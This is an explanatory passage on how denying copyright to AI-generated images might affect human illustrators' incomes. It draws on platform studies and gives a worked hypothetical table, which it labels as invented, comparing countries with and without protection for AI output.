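Average earnings can also rise because lower earners leave the profession. Suppose five artists earn $20,000 each and five earn $60,000, for an average of $40,000. If three of the lower earners lose their work and quit, the average for those who remain rises to about $48,600, although nobody earns more than before.

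### Separating AI from the ownership rule

All of these studies measure the effects of AI's arrival, not the effects of denying copyright to its output. NovelAI's launch changed what a machine could draw without changing who owned the drawings. Human artists might have lost as many stock sales, or more, if courts had given every user full copyright in AI output.

Commercial orders on Mihuashi are the closest thing to a clue about the effect of ownership. Commercial customers get wider rights to use a picture than personal customers, and they kept paying nearly the same prices. This fits the prediction by Cuntz and colleagues that clients who need ownership will cut their hiring less. But the Mihuashi study suggests a simpler reason, that AI pictures weren't yet good enough for commercial work, and also mentions worries about the images developers had used for training.

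To separate the two effects, researchers would need to compare similar clients in a country that protects AI output and one that doesn't. The invented figures below show how this would work, using the change in spending on human illustrators after AI arrives.

| | Clients who need ownership | Other clients |
|---|---|---|
| Country that protects AI output | −40% | −40% |
| Country that doesn't | −20% | −42% |

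In this example, denying copyright preserves 20% of the first group's original spending and loses another 2% of the second group's. The rule leaves illustrators better off overall if clients who need ownership account for more than about 9% of the original spending. Even then, a researcher who looked only at the second country would see illustrators losing work everywhere and might conclude that the rule had not helped them.

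Nobody has compared human creators' incomes with and without copyright in AI output. The closest study, by Li, Cheah and Kim, looked at freelance platforms after the 2023 American ruling. It found that prices for AI art fell 32%, but that figure does not cover what human artists earned. If Britain abolishes its copyright for computer-generated works, researchers could test the effect by tracking what British publishers and advertisers spend on human illustrators. But the government found that hardly anyone uses that right, so abolishing it may change little.

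No one has yet measured the effect on incomes, but its direction probably differs by type of work. Denying ownership of AI output should help people who sell something their client has to own, such as a script, a logo or a character, as long as the client can't pass off AI work as human. Stock photographers and painters of menu pictures should notice almost no difference. Artists who rely heavily on AI will probably lose income, because they will have less ownership to sell.
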